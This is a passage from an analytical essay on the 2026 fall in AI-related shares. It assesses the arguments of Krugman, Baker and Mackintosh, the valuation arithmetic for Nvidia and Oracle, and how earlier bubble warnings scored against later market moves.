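On 23 November, the economist Paul Krugman declared that the bubble had burst. In *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (Krugman, 2026), he admits he is less confident than he was about the American housing bubble in 2005, because AI is radically new. He also says he doesn't understand the technology or the markets well enough to forecast AI companies' profits. He relies instead on the "Buffett indicator", the total market value of American shares divided by GDP. On 30 September 2026 it was well above its dot-com peak, and AI companies made up almost half the value of the S&P 500.

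Then he considers what could justify such a high ratio. AI might make the economy grow much faster, though productivity growth so far is only slightly above its 20-year average. Or it might shift income from wages to profits, which he thinks is already happening. He grants both for the sake of argument. His main objection is that the profits might not go to the companies whose shares have risen, because they face too much competition to become the next Microsoft.

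The indicator is the weakest part of this argument. It had already passed its dot-com peak by the end of 2020, and the S&P 500 has almost doubled since then. The indicator also does not account for how profitable companies are or how much they earn abroad. His point about competition is much more specific and does not depend on the indicator.

Krugman published before trading began that Monday, when the chip index stood at 8,409. By 4 December it was 11% higher, but eleven days is too short a period to show whether he was right. His verdict came after a 43% fall, so readers could no longer use it to avoid that loss, though it could help them decide whether to expect another.

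He does expect further falls, because the dot-com crash came in stages and he thinks the first was about as large as the fall in AI shares. That comparison holds for chip shares but not for the Nasdaq, which had lost 37% by late May 2000, twice its loss in autumn 2026. The Nasdaq then gained 35% by mid-July 2000 before falling again, so a partial recovery is poor evidence that the worst is over.

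### Baker on cheap AI

Krugman credits the argument about competition to Baker, who gives the numbers in *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* (2026). The most advanced American models cost up to $40 per million tokens of output (a token is about three quarters of a word). Chinese companies publish "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, and some of them cost less than 50 cents per million tokens. Baker thinks the Chinese models are good enough for almost everything people want. OpenAI and Anthropic sell cheap models as well, but at 50 cents per million tokens, a company would have to sell 10¹⁸ tokens a year, enough for about 75 trillion twenty-page papers, to earn $500 billion.

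The arithmetic is right, but papers are a misleading unit because AI agents use most of their tokens on reasoning and code that nobody reads. Google alone was processing about 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month in October 2025. At that rate, 10¹⁸ tokens would take 64 years, but Google's volume had risen more than a hundredfold in the previous 18 months.

The price matters even more than the volume:

| Average price per million tokens | Tokens needed for $500 billion a year | Compared with Google's yearly rate in October 2025 |
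|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 1,000 quadrillion | 64 times |
| $5 | 100 quadrillion | 6 times |
| $40 | 12.5 quadrillion | 0.8 times |

The disagreement is about how many customers will pay for the best model when one a few months behind costs a hundredth as much. Baker writes that "almost no one has any use" for the advanced models. OpenAI's $50 billion suggests this is wrong, since its customers could already switch to cheaper ones. But that figure had stopped growing, as he would expect if customers were beginning to switch.

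His warning also does not depend on AI disappointing anyone. AI could change the world and its makers could still earn little, as in Warren Buffett's 1999 warning about cars and airlines.

### Mackintosh's comparison with 2000

On 22 November, *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (Mackintosh, 2026) compared well-known technology companies listed in both booms. It gives how far each company's shares had fallen from their high by the end of 2000, and how far they had fallen from their 2026 high.

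| Company | 2000 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | −60% | −64% |
| Oracle | −37% | −60% |
| Cisco | −52% | −30% |
| Micron | −63% | −53% |
| Qualcomm | −54% | −42% |
| Seagate | −37% | −60% |
| Nvidia | −62% | −48% |
| Average | −52% | −51% |

The averages are almost identical, and he concludes that it would be hard to call only one of the two episodes a burst bubble. The S&P 500 also fell by similar amounts, almost 15% in 2000 and 12% in 2026.

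The list makes the two episodes look more alike than they were, because six of the seven companies make chips, storage or network equipment, and equipment suppliers did worst in 2026. The Nasdaq as a whole lost 51% between its peak and the end of 2000, nearly three times as much as in autumn 2026. The list also leaves out the dot-com companies that went bankrupt. Micron's shares had risen so much that in early November 2026, after losing 22% in a week, they were still worth almost three times as much as a year earlier. A 53% fall after such a rise can leave most long-standing shareholders with a profit.

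Mackintosh himself points out the largest difference, which is that a recession followed the dot-com crash and helped cause another deep fall in 2001. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, but unemployment fell to 4%.

### The optimists' reply, and what Nvidia's price required

The investment strategist Ed Yardeni gave a different explanation on 8 November in *GLOBAL MARKETS CALL* (Yardeni, 2026). He called the backlash against AI "a speed bump, not a roadblock", because profits abroad were still rising while valuations fell. His headline describes air coming out of the AI bubble, so he evidently thinks a bubble can deflate without ending the boom. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reports a similar hope from 30 October, that limits on spending could make the boom last longer.

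Yardeni's timing was poor, since the worst week was still to come. But Nvidia's results are strong evidence for his view. Its quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, up 103% in a year, and it expected about $130 billion for the next quarter. On the afternoon of 4 December its shares were trading at about $139 (Ivanov 2026, *Nasdaq 100 falls 2.2% as Nvidia drops 7.6% on AI profit doubts*), down 26% from $189 on 8 October 2025. Because revenue had doubled while the price fell, investors were paying 64% less for each dollar of sales.

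The calculation that made Yahoo's price look implausible in 2000 gives a very different result for Nvidia. As before, the buyer wants to earn 10% a year for ten years and then sells at 30 times profit. Nvidia has about 24.3 billion shares and in recent years has kept roughly 55% of its revenue as profit.

| Date | Price | Market value | Yearly profit at the time | Profit needed in ten years | Growth needed each year |
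|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2025 | $189 | $4.6 trillion | About $130 billion | $400 billion | 12% |
| 6 October 2026 | $239 | $5.8 trillion | About $255 billion | $500 billion | 7% |
| 4 December 2026 | $139 | $3.4 trillion | About $255 billion | $290 billion | 1% |

To justify their share prices, Yahoo needed profits to grow 69% a year and Cisco 24%. Nvidia needed only 7%, even at its peak. Anyone who defines a bubble as a price that no reasonable future could justify cannot call Nvidia a bubble, unless its profits were a product of the boom.

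Many sceptics believe that. If data-centre spending falls and Nvidia's profit halves, the growth it needs from there rises to 15% a year at the October price and 9% at the December price. Those rates are demanding for a company of its size, though not absurd. Shiller's CAPE, which smooths out unusually good or bad years, is little help here because it would include years when Nvidia was a fraction of its present size.

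Croucher offers a compromise, arguing that the fall reflected how companies had paid for AI rather than the worth of AI itself. This fits the fact that shares in heavily indebted companies fell furthest. It is less reassuring for investors than it may seem, because they own shares in those companies and not in the technology.

### Oracle's crash came first

The sceptics were most clearly right about Oracle. Its shares rose 36% to a record close of $328 on 10 September 2025, after it announced enormous orders for computing power. Journalists then revealed that most of the orders came from OpenAI, which had agreed to pay about $300 billion over roughly five years from 2027. That is about $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's annualised revenue in November 2026.

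By the end of 2025, nine months before the Nasdaq peaked, Oracle's shares had already crashed to $195, 41% below their record. They recovered to around $250 during 2026, judging by Mackintosh's figures, but closed at $97.52 on 4 December, below $100 for the first time since May 2023. Phillips (2026), in *'One of the Worst Decisions in Business History'*, calculates that $25,000 invested the day after the record would have shrunk to about $7,900. Baker says that Oracle, unlike the other large cloud companies, has no hugely profitable older business to pay for its data centres.

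In September 2025, an investor could have compared the contract with OpenAI's revenue, which was about $13 billion a year. The comparison required no theory of bubbles and was much more useful than any statement that month about AI shares in general.

### The warnings scored

The table applies the scoring rule to the warnings of 8 October 2025. The Nasdaq's peak is estimated from its later falls, and the chip index's 2025 levels are approximate.

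| | Nasdaq | Chip index | Nvidia | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning level, 8 October 2025 | 23,043 | About 6,850 | $189 | $289 |
| Further rise to the peak | Nearly 20% | About 115% | 26% | 8% |
| Lead time | 12 months | 8 months | 12 months | 8 days |
| Largest drawdown so far | About 18% | 43% | 47.5% | 70% |
| Crash (at least 40% within two years)? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 December 2026, against warning level | +5% | About +37% | −26% | −66% |
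| 4 December 2026, against Altman's remark in August 2025 | +12% | About +60% | −23% | −61% |
| Lasting fall below warning level? | No | No | Too early to say | Yes |

Three of the four have crashed, but only two are below their level when the warnings were made. The chip index fell 43% from its peak, yet its lowest close in November was still more than 20% above its level of October 2025. Someone who heeded a warning and sold that October would therefore have sold at a lower price than the index reached even in the crash.

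So far, investors in the Nasdaq would have earned almost the same whether or not they sold on the Bank of England's warning. On 24 November the Nasdaq-100, which covers the exchange's largest non-financial companies, was back at about 25,100, its level on the day of the warning. By 4 December the broader Nasdaq index was 5% above its level at the warning, while cash had earned between 4% and 5% over the same 14 months. Including dividends, a saver who sold everything and held cash had therefore given up about one percentage point.

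The base rates from Greenwood and colleagues were a useful guide to chip shares. By 22 June 2026 the chip index had gained about 165% in two years, while the S&P 500 had gained less than 50%. About half of the American industries with such a run-up crashed within two years, and the chip index crashed five months later. This adds only one case to a small sample, and the study covered whole industries, not this index. But investors could have applied the rule without an opinion about AI, and it would have shown the risk before the crash.

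Cahn's and Covello's doubts of June 2024 look worse when judged by the indexes, which have risen by a third or more since then. Nvidia is again an exception, closing on 20 November 2026 at about $125.50, slightly less than on the day Goldman Sachs published its report. Its quarterly revenue had almost quadrupled in between. A shareholder who followed Covello's advice to stay invested would have seen the shares nearly double and then lose the whole gain.
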